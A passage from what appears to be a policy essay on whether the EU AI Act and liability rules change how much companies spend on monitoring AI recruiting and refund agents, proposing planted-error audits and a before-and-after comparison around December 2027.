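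Compliance can also take time away from monitoring. The NIST workshop participant whose field study needed months of approval complained about this. The risk is greatest when a rule requires a document instead of a result. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking the retailer to plant 50 unfair rejections among the recruiting agent's decisions and report how many its reviewers caught. The retailer couldn't pass by writing a better policy, though it could cheat by making the planted cases too easy to spot.

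### Evidence that outside pressure changes budgets

The AI Act's main monitoring duties don't apply yet, so it is too early to measure their effect. Companies have already spent money preparing for them. According to the 2026 amendment, compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards and national authorities were late. But the money companies spent could have gone to lawyers and consultants rather than to better monitoring.

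Comparisons between regulated and unregulated companies are only weak evidence of the law's effect on monitoring. Financial companies in New Relic's survey gave security and compliance as their main reason for investing in observability, but banks move more money than retailers and attract more thieves, so they would probably monitor more closely even without any rules. The AI Act may not increase their budgets much, because Article 26 lets financial institutions meet its monitoring duty by following governance rules that already apply to them.

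Anderson's history of cash machines is better evidence that liability matters, but the evidence concerns fraud rather than security budgets. American banks spent less on security, although they bore more of the losses. If liability works the same way for agents, companies may switch from recording everything to blocking the most harmful actions, and their monitoring budgets could fall.

The new deadlines will allow a better test. From December 2027, a company could have a new recruiting agent that the Act covers and a refund agent that it doesn't. Researchers could compare how the checks on each agent change around that date. A tight budget or a new security chief would tend to affect both agents, so if only the checks on the recruiting agent changed, the law would probably be the cause. Researchers should count the errors that each agent's checks catch as well as the money spent, because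 a company could double its spending on the recruiting agent by hiring someone to fill in forms, without catching any more errors.
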